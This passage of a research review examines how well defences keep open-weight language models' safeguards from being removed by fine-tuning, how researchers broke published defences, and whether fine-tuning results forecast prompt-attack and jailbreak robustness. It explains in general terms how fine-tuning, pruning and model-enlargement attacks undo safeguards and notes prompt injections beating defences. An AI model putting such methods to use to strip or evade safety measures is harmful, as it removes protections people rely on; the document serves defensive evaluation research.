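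The count of 72 makes the results sound more uniform than they are, because it includes a rise of 0.022 and one of 0.520 alike. Each defended model also had only one run per learning rate, with a single random seed. In one clear exception, VAA, a defence that gives extra training to the refusals a model forgets most easily, kept Zephyr's harm score at or below 0.069 throughout the attack at every learning rate. But this model scored only 0.425 on general ability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, and fell to 0.378 by the end of the run at the highest rate. Some of its low harm score may reflect poor answers.

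Other runs also damaged the model. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked the VAA version of Qwen at the highest rate, harm peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. CTRAP is meant to cause this kind of collapse, but on Zephyr at the same rate, harm rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. With Vaccine, which uses the first objective, the attack made Llama 2 both more harmful and more capable than the released model, raising harm from 0.013 to 0.393 and ability from 0.451 to 0.537.

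The study used one set of harmful examples and one kind of fine-tuning, and none of the six defences works by scrambling representations. It also used the ability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences. These limits matter more for ranking the defences than for judging the claim that surviving a short attack means surviving a long one, which a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute.

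### Tuning a defence against a weak attack

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to test whether the defences just needed better settings. They first weakened their LoRA attack, limiting it to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful, and searched for the version that worked best against three undefended models. They then tuned two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR, to withstand that version. Finally, they searched again for the most effective weak attack and the most effective strong attack on each tuned model.

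Tuning sometimes helped a great deal against the weak attack. With Booster, the harm score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. With the version of TAR, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on a Llama chat model. Hossain and colleagues repeated the search after tuning, so the 0.07 shows resistance to a whole class of weak attacks, not just to one that the defence had memorised.

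Under the strong attack, every configuration scored at least 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. One tuned model had scored 0.07 under the weak attack, which as a forecast was too low by at least 0.75. Another had scored 0.41, so the weak results didn't usefully separate better defences from worse ones. The strong attack was longer and also used a larger share of harmful data, so length alone may not explain the higher scores. An attacker can increase both at will.

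### Knowledge the model never learned

All of these defences start from a model that already has the unwanted ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering instead. They removed documents about biology relevant to weapons, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The filter works in two stages. A program searches each document for terms on a specialist word list, then sends any document with two or more of them to a small language model trained to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training. A stricter version skips the second stage and discards every document flagged in the first, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.

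O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and that three other language models could all answer 32% of the questions from the options alone. They excluded those 32% to better measure the effect of filtering. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 35%. The filtered and unfiltered models had about the same general abilities.

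O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject. They ran this attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best earlier defences.

The best clue to the reason comes from a separate experiment, in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on harmless encyclopaedia articles about general topics. Biology scores recovered rapidly in models protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts the representations of a subject after the main training, but didn't change in the filtered models. As with TAR, unrelated text could only bring back knowledge that the model still had.

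O'Brien and colleagues expect data to become the bottleneck, since an attacker has to supply whatever the model never learned. They note that WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Their own attack needed only 17 hours of computing on two processors. They say nobody yet understands how the effort spent on building such a dataset relates to the success of an attack that uses it.

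The argument only works for facts, because a model can become abusive or compliant without learning from any particular document. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked small models that another team had trained without toxic text, the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to corrupt. Even for facts, the effectiveness of filtering depends heavily on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues mention that a team at OpenAI found one implementation of filtering ineffective in the company's own open-weight model.

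### Claimed and independently measured resistance

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* compares this attack with those in ten earlier studies that tried to recover biology knowledge. It lists the longest attack each study ran, whether or not the defence survived it. Four of the ten stopped at 20 steps or fewer, and the longest ran for 3,000. Many published claims of resistance therefore rest on tests too short to detect a failure that takes a few hundred steps to develop.

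Steps are a poor measure of an attack's size, though, because one step may process a single example or more than a hundred. Multiplying the steps by the number of examples per step gives 160,000 examples processed for *Deep Ignorance* and at most 64,000 for the next largest attacks. By this count, the *Deep Ignorance* attack is at least 2.5 times as large as the others, a smaller gap than 10,000 steps against 1,000 or 500.

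The usual summary of the field also confuses examples with steps. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas other teams' tests find that the best defences last several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger, because several hundred steps can easily involve several thousand examples. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) gave a lower figure of a few dozen to perhaps a couple of hundred steps, and credited data filtering with roughly a tenfold improvement. Casper also co-led *Deep Ignorance*, so the tenfold estimate isn't independent.

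Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They attacked models that other teams had released, using five learning rates and three random seeds. A run ended when the model scored above 60% on the relevant measure, broke down, or reached the step limit.

| Safeguard | Developers' result | Result from Rosati and colleagues |
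|---|---|---|
| RepNoise (refusals) | Over 90% refusals after up to 10,000 harmful examples | Over 60% harmful answers after 63 to 216 steps at four rates; 10% after the full run at the slowest |
| TAR (biology) | 35% on WMDP-Bio, averaged over 26 attacks, mostly of 500 steps | Over 60% after 66 to 126 steps at four rates; 31% after 510 steps at the slowest |
| Data filtering (biology) | Resisted 10,000 steps | Over 60% after about 126 steps at the fastest rate; 48% after 510 steps at the next fastest |

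In TAR's row, the model was still close to guessing after 510 steps at the slowest learning rate, but it failed within 66 steps at a faster one. A model that resists a long attack may therefore only have been attacked slowly.

The result for data filtering may not be the refutation it appears to be, because the two attacks taught different things. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific documents. Rosati and colleagues trained on 1,020 of the benchmark's own questions and tested on the other 255, so their attack could also teach the shortcuts. A filtered model that learned to answer every question with a shortcut, and still got 35% of the others right, would score about 55% without learning any biology. Shortcuts may therefore explain much of the rise from 41% to 62%.

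At the fastest rate, nine defences added after training lasted between 20 and 66 steps and an undefended Llama model lasted 10, so the filtered model still lasted longest. Some of its advantage may come from the underlying model, which hardly learned at the three slowest rates even without filtering. The re-test supports the ranking in *Deep Ignorance* but not the use of its 10,000-step figure as a general measure of durability.

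### Whether a defence can slow retraining for good

Rosati and colleagues also asked whether a developer could make retraining slow in a way that an attacker can't reverse. Their starting point is a standard result about optimisation. For well-behaved problems, the best method that relies on gradients alone is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest possible error once the number of steps, k, satisfies

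k ≥ √(2LD²/ε) − 1

D is the distance between the starting weights and the ones the attacker needs. L measures curvature, or how sharply the gradient can change from one point to the next. High curvature forces the attacker to take small steps, because large ones overshoot.

A defender can increase two quantities in the formula, D and the curvature. D is hard to change, since a trained model already lies close to good weights for most tasks. A third idea is to trap the attacker at a point where the gradient vanishes but the error is still high. This fails because such points are rare in large networks, hard to find and possible to escape. Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef, raises the curvature enormously without noticeably changing the model's answers. At sufficient strength, ordinary fine-tuning wrecked the protected models before it could retrain them, at every learning rate they tried.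 SpecDef blocks legitimate fine-tuning as thoroughly as it blocks attacks.

They then proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. Under standard assumptions about the network, a developer can only raise curvature without limit by enlarging certain values in the weight matrices. If the largest of these values is M, an attacker can reduce it to its k-th root by making the model about k times as large (k is now a whole number). An M of one million falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size and to 100 in a model three times the size. The developer can multiply M by a hundred with almost no effort, but the model size the attacker needs grows much more slowly than M. In a test on a small model, undoing a defence of strength 100,000 took about four times as many weights, and undoing a defence of strength 10 million took about ten times as many.

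The proof applies to defences that work by slowing the optimisation, and it doesn't cover attackers who could afford to train a new model from scratch. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences are useful against accidents and attackers with little skill or money, but can't protect a model against determined attackers.

Data filtering works differently because it deprives the attacker of facts as well as slowing the attack. But *Deep Ignorance* doesn't establish that missing knowledge must be slow to return. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical constructions in which filtering removes everything on a subject, yet a single training step restores the ability. It also reports an experiment in which some internal weights of the released *Deep Ignorance* models were rescaled without changing the models' answers.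 One rescaling made the filtered model score 8.7 percentage points higher on WMDP-Bio after a short attack, and a different one made the unfiltered model score 17.3 points lower. Neither change added or removed knowledge, so the speed of relearning depends on more than what a model knows.

No known result shows permanent protection, and Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A developer can only hope to control how much fine-tuning and data that takes.

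### When a cost curve may be extended

Once a model has failed at some training budget, it has failed at every larger one, but resistance at one budget may not last at a larger one. An attacker who trains for 3,000 steps can keep the version from step 1,000, so the relevant quantity is the highest harm reached so far by a version that is still useful. That maximum can't fall as the budget grows, even if the model's harmfulness drops with further training, as it did for the VAA version of Qwen.

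Evidence of resistance carries over only under narrower conditions. The curve has to show the most damaging result across many learning rates at each budget, or it may reflect a slow attack rather than a strong defence. Each point also has to come from an attack scheduled for that length. The early points in the study by Zloczower and colleagues come from runs scheduled for 3,375 steps. The learning rate was still rising at those points, so a shorter attack with its own schedule might have done more damage in the same number of steps.

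If a curve meets these conditions and stays flat while the budget doubles several times, it is reasonable to assume that it will stay flat for one more doubling, but not for a hundredfold increase. VAA on Zephyr stayed low through the last doubling, from about 1,600 steps to 3,375, but Zloczower and colleagues decline to say whether it would survive a longer attack.

The best unit for the horizontal axis also depends on the safeguard. Training steps are a sensible measure of effort for attacks on refusals, because the attacker needs little data and can reuse it, but the amount of new, relevant text is more informative when the model lacks the knowledge. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* passed through its documents twice, so about half of its 305 million tokens were repeats, and a third pass would have added no facts. If the discarded documents were of average length, the strict filter removed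 roughly 42 billion tokens from the main training phase, much of it harmless. The safeguard should fail somewhere between the amount of text the attack used and the amount the filter removed, but a curve that ends where the attack did can't show where.

The surest way to test whether resistance lasts is to continue the attack until the defence fails. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports its results this way. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during the main training, also trained the model to predict such text badly. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model level with an unfiltered one. For a model with 1 billion weights, the attacker needed more than 20 times as much as after filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had less success with a related method. They added false biology documents late in training,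 which slowed relearning slightly on one test and often raised the scores on others.

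## Whether fine-tuning results predict other kinds of attack

The comparisons so far are between one fine-tuning attack and another. An attacker may use a different method, and anyone attacking a closed model usually has to, because the company lets users send prompts but not change the weights. If a fine-tuning test could predict how a model will respond to prompts that nobody has written yet, companies would have a reason to run it on closed models too. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far of whether it can.

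### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

The team started from one open-weight model, the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. They trained it to unlearn dangerous biology with eight methods, including RepNoise and TAR, and saved eight copies at even intervals during each training run. Later copies had lost more of the knowledge than early ones, so the models varied enough to measure a correlation across them. A TAR model released by the method's developers brought the total to 65.

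They attacked every model in eleven ways and measured how much each attack raised its accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Five were prompt attacks. Three of these search automatically for wording that works, one has another language model propose the wording, and one is a prompt written by a person. The other six were tampering attacks. Two disturb the model's internal values as it reads the question, one deletes a small share of the weights (pruning), and one fine-tunes the model on harmless encyclopaedia text. The last two fine-tune it on biology text, one by adjusting all the weights and the other with LoRA.

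Each attack had to work on any question, so it couldn't succeed by steering the model to the right answer letter on just one. None of the unlearning methods had trained on the prompt attacks, so Che and colleagues treated them as stand-ins for unforeseen attacks. They are imperfect stand-ins because the success rates of the five attacks correlate with each other at between 0.78 and 0.97, which makes them closer to one independent test than to five.

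A ruined model also does badly at biology, so the team gave each model an unlearning score:

U = [(B₀ − B) − (G₀ − G)] / (B₀ − 0.25)

B is the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and G is its average score on three tests of general ability. B₀ and G₀ are the same scores for the original Llama model, and 0.25 is the accuracy expected from guessing. U is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that can only guess at biology questions but has kept all its general ability. The best model trained with circuit breaking had a U of 0.96, because its biology accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26 while its general ability fell by only 0.01. The best TAR model's biology accuracy fell nearly as much, but its general ability also fell, from 0.65 to 0.27, so its U was 0.09.

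Most of the analysis weights each model in proportion to this score, so the circuit-breaking model has more than ten times the influence of the TAR model. This weighting is reasonable for a developer who wants a usable product, but TAR was the only one of the eight methods that withstood fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning as an upper limit

The claim that fine-tuning results predict prompt attacks can mean two things. Let F be the harm a model does after fine-tuning and P the harm it does after the most effective prompt attack. The claim could mean that P is rarely larger than F, so F is a cautious upper limit on P. It could also mean that models with a higher F tend to have a higher P, so F can be used to rank models by P. Either can be true without the other. If F is 0.65 for every model and P varies between 0.2 and 0.4, F is always an upper limit but can't be used to rank the models. If P is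 always F + 0.1, F gives a perfect ranking but is never an upper limit.

The evidence for the upper limit is strong within this study. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy at least as much as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then ran a harder test with a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Team members who worked on the defences had no access to this attack. The limit held on 60 of the 65 models.

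Someone who can change a model's weights can also write prompts for it, so the most damaging combination of the two must do at least as much harm as the most damaging prompt alone. But nobody can run the most damaging combination, only particular attacks with particular settings, and any of these may do less harm than a good prompt. The rate of such exceptions rose from about 2% to about 8% when the prompt attack came from outside the published set. The models come in groups of eight from the same training run, so five exceptions could be scattered failures or a regular failure of one method.

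The limit is also very loose. On the best model from each method, the most effective prompt attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points. The most effective tampering attack raised it by 31 to 47 points for seven of the methods and by 8 points for TAR. Prompts raised the circuit-breaking model's accuracy by 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. A company that used the 40-point increase to estimate the effect of prompts would have rejected a closed model that resisted prompt attacks well.

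If a model stays harmless after serious attempts at fine-tuning, that is some evidence that prompts won't make it dangerous either. But if fine-tuning makes it dangerous, as it did with nearly every useful model here, we learn little about whether prompts would too.

### Which attacks rank models

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to see how much the eleven attacks had in common. Each model is a point with eleven coordinates, one for each attack's success against it. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most, the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first three components accounted for 89% of the total variance, so three numbers per model are enough to reconstruct most of its eleven results. If the attacks were unrelated and varied equally, three components would account for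 only about 3/11, or 27%.

The attacks therefore overlap a great deal, but the 89% figure doesn't mean that any one of them predicts the others. The team centred each attack's results on zero but didn't describe any rescaling, so the attacks whose results vary most dominate the total variance. If a fine-tuning attack's results had a standard deviation of 10 points and a prompt attack's had one of 3, the fine-tuning attack would contribute about eleven times as much variance. The three components could then describe the fine-tuning results very well but the prompt results rather badly. Taking eight copies from each training run also makes the data simpler than data from 65 separately built models would be.

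The largest component separates the two biology fine-tuning attacks from all the others. A second analysis, which groups attacks by how closely their results correlate, leads to a similar conclusion. It places pruning and harmless fine-tuning with the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The two biology fine-tuning attacks resemble each other less than prompt attacks resemble disturbances of the model's internal values.

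Support for the ranking claim varies by tampering attack. Four attacks correlated clearly with the success of the best prompt attack: the two that disturb the model's internal values, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text. Correlations with the success of the UK AI Security Institute's private attack were weaker, and were clear only for pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text. Fine-tuning on the forbidden subject, which is what people usually mean by a robustness test, mainly supplies the upper limit.

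This is probably partly because the scores after the strongest tampering attack were too similar to rank meaningfully. The best models from seven of the eight methods scored between 0.57 and 0.71, close to the original model's 0.70. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning disturb a model without teaching it biology, so their results depend on how weakly the knowledge was suppressed, and prompts have to exploit the same weakness. Tampering and prompts can also rank models differently. Tampering raised the circuit-breaking model's accuracy by 40 points, compared with 31 for a model trained with a method that misdirects activations on the forbidden subject, but prompts raised it by 2 points, compared with 8 for the other model.

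If the pattern holds elsewhere, some published scores exclude the most informative results. For example, TamperBench's average for malicious attacks leaves out the two attacks that fine-tune on harmless text, on the understandable grounds that nobody runs them with bad intent.

### Adding tampering results to a forecast

A company with a closed model will already have tested it with prompts, so it needs to know whether tampering tests would add anything. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict the success of the most successful prompt attack on a model from the success of a few other attacks. They checked each regression on models from an unlearning method not used to fit it, and left one prompt attack at a time out of the predictors. With four predictors, allowing tampering attacks as predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83,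 which raises the variance explained from about 59% to 69%.

Some of this gain comes from having more sets of attacks to choose from. The lower figure is for the best set of prompt attacks, and the higher one is for the best set drawn from all the attacks. The second group of sets includes every set in the first, so adding tampering attacks could not have made the result worse. With one prompt attack held out, there are 5 ways to choose four predictors from the remaining prompt attacks, and 330 ways once the six tampering attacks are included. The best of 330 sets will usually beat the best of 5 by a little, even if the tampering attacks don't help prediction.

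The team reasonably argue, however, that tampering results might add more to forecasts for a new kind of prompt attack than they did here. Their two most effective prompt attacks work in similar ways and correlate at 0.88, so when one is held out, the other is still among the predictors. This improves the forecast from prompt attacks alone, and a new kind of attack may have no such close match.

Tampering results also helped predict only the worst case. Averaged over all the prompt attacks, they didn't consistently improve the regressions' predictions of how well each attack would work, and results from other prompt attacks were the best predictors. This fits the idea that tampering probes weaknesses that ordinary prompts rarely reach.

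### One base model and a different task

All 65 models descend from the same Llama model through eight training procedures, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for other families. The models are also far from independent, so the researchers don't treat their significance values as formal tests. A correlation of 0.77 among 65 independent models would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.85. If the 65 models carried only as much information as eight independent ones, the interval would run from 0.14 to 0.96. The actual uncertainty is somewhere between these two cases.

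The forecasts were also weaker when the task changed. The models' WMDP-Bio scores correlated at 0.64 with their scores on the UK AI Security Institute's own test of biology abilities relevant to misuse. Che and colleagues tested whether tampering results on WMDP-Bio could predict the part of the institute's scores that ordinary WMDP-Bio scores didn't explain. The correlations were weak, except for pruning and harmless fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that tampering attacks can help predict the results of new attacks even if they don't help predict results on new tasks.

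They also repeated the experiment on refusals, using nine models that other groups had released. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was an "uncensored" model meant to comply with everything. Three components explained 96% of the variation, though a high figure means less with so few models. There was no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. However, with nine models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual level of confidence, so this result doesn't settle whether the two are related.

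Fine-tuning remained an upper limit for all of the nine models except the uncensored one. The original Llama model was a similar exception in the biology experiment, where the best prompt attack raised it to 0.75 and the best tampering attack only to 0.71. These exceptions matter little because both models had little or no safeguard for fine-tuning to remove.

A more serious exception was a private attack by the company Haize Labs that spreads its request over several turns of conversation. Models that were more vulnerable to the tampering attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to this one, but the tampering attacks generally weren't more successful than it was. Their success was therefore an upper limit for single-message prompts but not for this stronger form of prompting, which real attackers can be expected to adopt.

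### Hardened models and attacks without training

Every unlearning method that kept its model useful failed badly under fine-tuning. TAR didn't fail, but it left a model that could barely hold a conversation. The study therefore couldn't show whether a useful model that withstands fine-tuning would also withstand other attacks.

Two studies from 2026 tested models that developers had hardened against fine-tuning attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that attacks requiring no training raised these models' rate of harmful answers from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that other attacks requiring no training substantially increased harmful answers from three safeguarded open-weight models.

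These failures have two possible explanations. The hardened models may never have been as robust to fine-tuning as their developers believed, as with the defences that Qi and colleagues attacked again with new random seeds. In that case, fine-tuning could still give an upper limit on harm if done properly. Or the models may really have resisted fine-tuning but remained open to simpler methods, in which case the upper limit fails for the models people most want to use it on. Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, the developers' published results did not predict general safety.

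Fine-tuning defences are particularly vulnerable to other kinds of attack because most of them, as the previous section showed, try to make harmful learning slow, difficult or self-defeating. An attacker who only wants the model to use what it already knows doesn't need to teach it anything, so a barrier to learning may not stop them. Filtering the training data should work better against such attackers, since no prompt can bring out facts that a model never learned, though an attacker can sometimes supply the missing facts in the prompt.

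### When a defence targets the test

The correlations among the 65 models and the failures of the hardened ones are compatible if a score loses its predictive value once developers train models to do well on it. Suppose a model's robustness score is

R = G + S

where G is robustness that helps against every kind of attack and S is robustness that helps only against the attack in the test. Among models that nobody trained for the test, let G have a standard deviation of 1 and S an independent one of 0.5. The correlation between R and G is then 1/√1.25, or 0.89, and the best linear forecast adds 0.8 to the expected G for every extra point of R.

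Suppose a developer now trains a model against the test, which raises S by 2 but leaves general robustness, G, unchanged. The forecast of G still rises by 1.6. If many developers do the same with varying success, so that the standard deviation of S grows to 2, the correlation between R and G falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45. The score is still somewhat useful for ranking models, but anyone who applies the old forecast to the new models will overestimate their safety.

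Whether it happens depends on how much of the improvement goes into G and how much into S, and we need experiments to measure that. The language-model studies include too few hardened models to settle the question. Image-classifier researchers have trained hundreds of models against known attacks and then tested them against other attacks.

### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, such as the breed of a dog. In the usual attack, someone changes each pixel by at most a small amount, ε, to make the classifier give the wrong label. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the classifier to label the altered versions correctly. The developer then measures the classifier's robustness using the same attack.

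Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, asked what this does to robustness against other attacks. They trained 48 classifiers against eight attacks of varying strength and tested each one on attacks it hadn't met, including worst-case versions of fog, snow and image compression. Their score compares a classifier's accuracy under attack with the best accuracy that adversarial training achieves against that same attack, which counts as 100. The results for classifiers trained on the usual pixel attack were:

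| Largest pixel change in training (ε) | Score on the pixel attack | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to ε = 4, the two scores rise together, with a correlation above 0.99 across the first four rows. From ε = 4 onwards, the correlation is about −0.7. A developer who looked only at the pixel attack would have chosen ε = 16, which does worse on unforeseen attacks than ε = 4 and hardly better than ε = 2. But even the most heavily trained classifier scored 31.8 on unforeseen attacks, compared with 14.0 for the one without adversarial training.

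The reversal also doesn't occur with every training attack. When Kang and colleagues trained on a related attack that limits the total size of the change to the image, the average score on unforeseen attacks rose to 50.7 and then stayed almost level. Training on both pixel attacks together took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

### What a mathematical bound can add

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, tried to work out when robustness to one attack should carry over to another. They describe an attack by the set of altered images that the attacker may put in place of the original. The developer trains against a known set, S, and the real attacker has a larger set, T, that contains all of S and more. L_S and L_T are the classifier's average errors when the attacker picks the worst image from each set. L_T can't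 be smaller than L_S, so a good score on the known attack is only ever a best case. The bound limits how much worse things can get:

L_T − L_S ≤ ρσV(T)

The variation V(T) measures how far the classifier's internal features can move when an attacker switches between images in T, averaged over all the original images. The constants ρ and σ limit how strongly the error and the final decision respond to changes in the features. If the features hardly move whichever images the attacker picks, the new attack can't do much more damage than the old one.

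A developer who doesn't know T can't measure V(T), so Dai and colleagues look for an "expansion function", a rule that limits V(T) given V(S). They prove that such a rule exists for simple linear features and the common pixel attacks. No such rule exists if the known set contains only the unaltered image, because V(S) is then zero for every classifier, whatever its V(T). They have no proof for neural networks, but they tested 315 saved networks for each of two known attacks, and a linear function of V(S) with a fairly small slope bounded V(T) in every case they measured.

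They used the idea to build a defence that limits variation during training. Two networks of the same design had nearly equal accuracy under the attack they had trained on, 66.7% without the new method and 67.4% with it. When the attacker could also distort the shapes in the image, accuracy was 0.8% without the method and 34.4% with it. Results on the known attack alone could not have predicted this difference. The more robust network was about three percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

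The theory suggests a better predictor than the score, but it doesn't provide a usable forecast. Dai and colleagues say that their bounds can be quite loose and may poorly predict the error under unforeseen attacks. The bounds were also derived for attacks on the input. Fine-tuning changes the model instead, so a developer can't simply substitute a fine-tuning attack for S and a prompt attack for T.

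### Seven hundred classifiers

In a later and much larger test, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well robustness to the attack used in training predicts robustness to six unforeseen attacks. It covered 706 robust classifiers, 187 from earlier work and the rest trained for the study. Nearly all of them had been trained, in some form, against the attack used to score them, so by the simplest version of the argument above, their scores should have predicted very little.

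The known score predicted well when the new attack was similar. When the new attack still limited the size of pixel changes, but allowed larger changes or measured their size differently, the known score explained more than 70% of the variance in every set of models, equivalent to a correlation above 0.84. It predicted poorly for three of the four attacks that work in other ways. In one of the main sets, it explained almost none of the variance for an attack that distorts shapes and for one that limits how different the image looks to a perceptual model. Scores on the fourth attack, which shifts colours, correlated well with the known score.

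So a score can still have predictive value when the model was trained against the attack used to test it. The resemblance between the tested attack and the later one matters at least as much as that training, and the colour attack shows that researchers can't always judge the resemblance in advance. For language models, a fine-tuning score is therefore a more believable forecast of robustness to other fine-tuning attacks than to prompts. Even then, it can greatly underestimate the harm, as the longer and stronger attacks in the previous section showed.

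Some of the 706 classifiers ranked very differently under broader tests. One ranked 70th on the known attack in its set but third overall once Li and colleagues included unforeseen attacks and unfamiliar images. Another, trained with Dai and colleagues' method together with a perceptual attack, scored 29% on the standard attack and averaged 55% on four attacks of other kinds. A conventionally trained classifier scored 49% on the standard attack and averaged 19% on the other four. This comparison somewhat favors the classifier trained with the perceptual attack, because two of the four attacks resemble it. Larger networks did much better on the known attack without a matching gain on the unforeseen ones, so a forecast fitted to smaller networks would have overestimated how well larger ones resist unforeseen attacks.

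Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to estimate how a classifier with a perfect score on the known attack would perform against the unforeseen ones. They estimated a score between 35% and 52%, depending on the images and the training attack. This extrapolation goes well beyond the data, since the best model in their main ranking scored about 71% on the known attack, but it suggests that improving scores on that attack won't be enough to bring general robustness.

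*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, across many image classifiers, accuracy on familiar images linearly predicts accuracy on several kinds of unfamiliar images. Accuracy doesn't predict robustness to attacks in the same way, because ordinary training produces almost no robustness and some developers train specifically for it. A relationship between two measures that holds among similarly built models can fail once developers train some of them to improve one measure directly.

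### Training on the benchmark in language models

One small experiment of this kind has tested prompt attacks on language models. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, fine-tuned two older models on the prompts in HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The success rate of attacks fell by 27.9% on average for those prompts and by 26.1% for a new set, so nearly all of the improvement carried over.

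That is good evidence against the simplest worry, that models merely memorise the benchmark. But new requests are a much smaller change than a new kind of attack. In the same review, advanced attacks that use several turns or an elaborate structure still succeeded roughly 53% to 80% of the time against two of the most robust models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The missing experiment for fine-tuning would produce a table like Kang and colleagues'. Researchers would train the same language model against fine-tuning attacks at increasing strength, check that each version stayed useful, and then test every version against prompt attacks and other kinds of tampering not used in the training. If the two kinds of robustness rose together at first and then diverged, developers would know roughly how far they can trust a fine-tuning score and when to stop training for it. The main obstacle is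 that developers lack a defence they can strengthen gradually without damaging the model as badly as TAR did.

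## What the record of broken defences allows one to forecast

When developers publish a defence with a robustness score, they implicitly forecast that other people's attacks will do about as badly as their own. Other researchers have since attacked many of these defences, so we can check the forecasts. The record for fine-tuning is short, consisting mainly of Qi and colleagues' re-test of RepNoise and TAR and a few later studies, such as the one in which Zloczower and colleagues ran longer attacks. The record is longer for defences against altered images and prompts.

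### Three rounds of re-tests

In 2018, the machine learning conference ICLR accepted nine papers that each claimed, without a mathematical proof, that a defence protected image classifiers from an attacker with full access to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked all nine defences and published the results before the conference met. Six defences failed completely, one failed partly and two held. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel affects the classifier's error. The seven defences that failed blocked these attacks by making the gradient missing, random or useless, but attacks built for each defence still found images that fooled the classifier.

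Developers then improved their testing. The share who tried attacks designed for their own defence rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that circumvented all 13 of the better-tested defences it examined. Most of these defences added no robustness. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all 13 teams, and the 12 that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

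Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for 12 defences that protect language models against prompt attacks. These attacks include prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. In the re-test, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the lowest success rate was 71%. The defences dated from 2024 and 2025, and one was three months old. The team also held a competition in which more than 500 participants together beat every defence they faced.

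Some of the results from the three studies, as the rough share of attacks that each defence withstood:

| Defence | Re-test | Developers' result | Result of re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 2018 | 16% | 15% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.2% |
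| The Odds Are Odd | 2020 | 71% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2025 | 98% | 4% |

Most of the reported scores were far too high, and they could also mislead anyone choosing between two defences. Thermometer encoding, which changes how the classifier represents colours, had a reported score of 80% but kept only 30%. Ordinary adversarial training kept 47% on the same images with the same limit on pixel changes. In the language-model study, most of the reported attack success rates were too close to zero to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues add that defences whose near-zero attack success rates come only from public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

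New techniques explain only part of these failures. Athalye and colleagues did develop some, but Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and Nasr and colleagues applied existing ideas with more care and computing power. Many of the forecasts failed because the original tests were weak, so a better test at the time could have exposed the problem.

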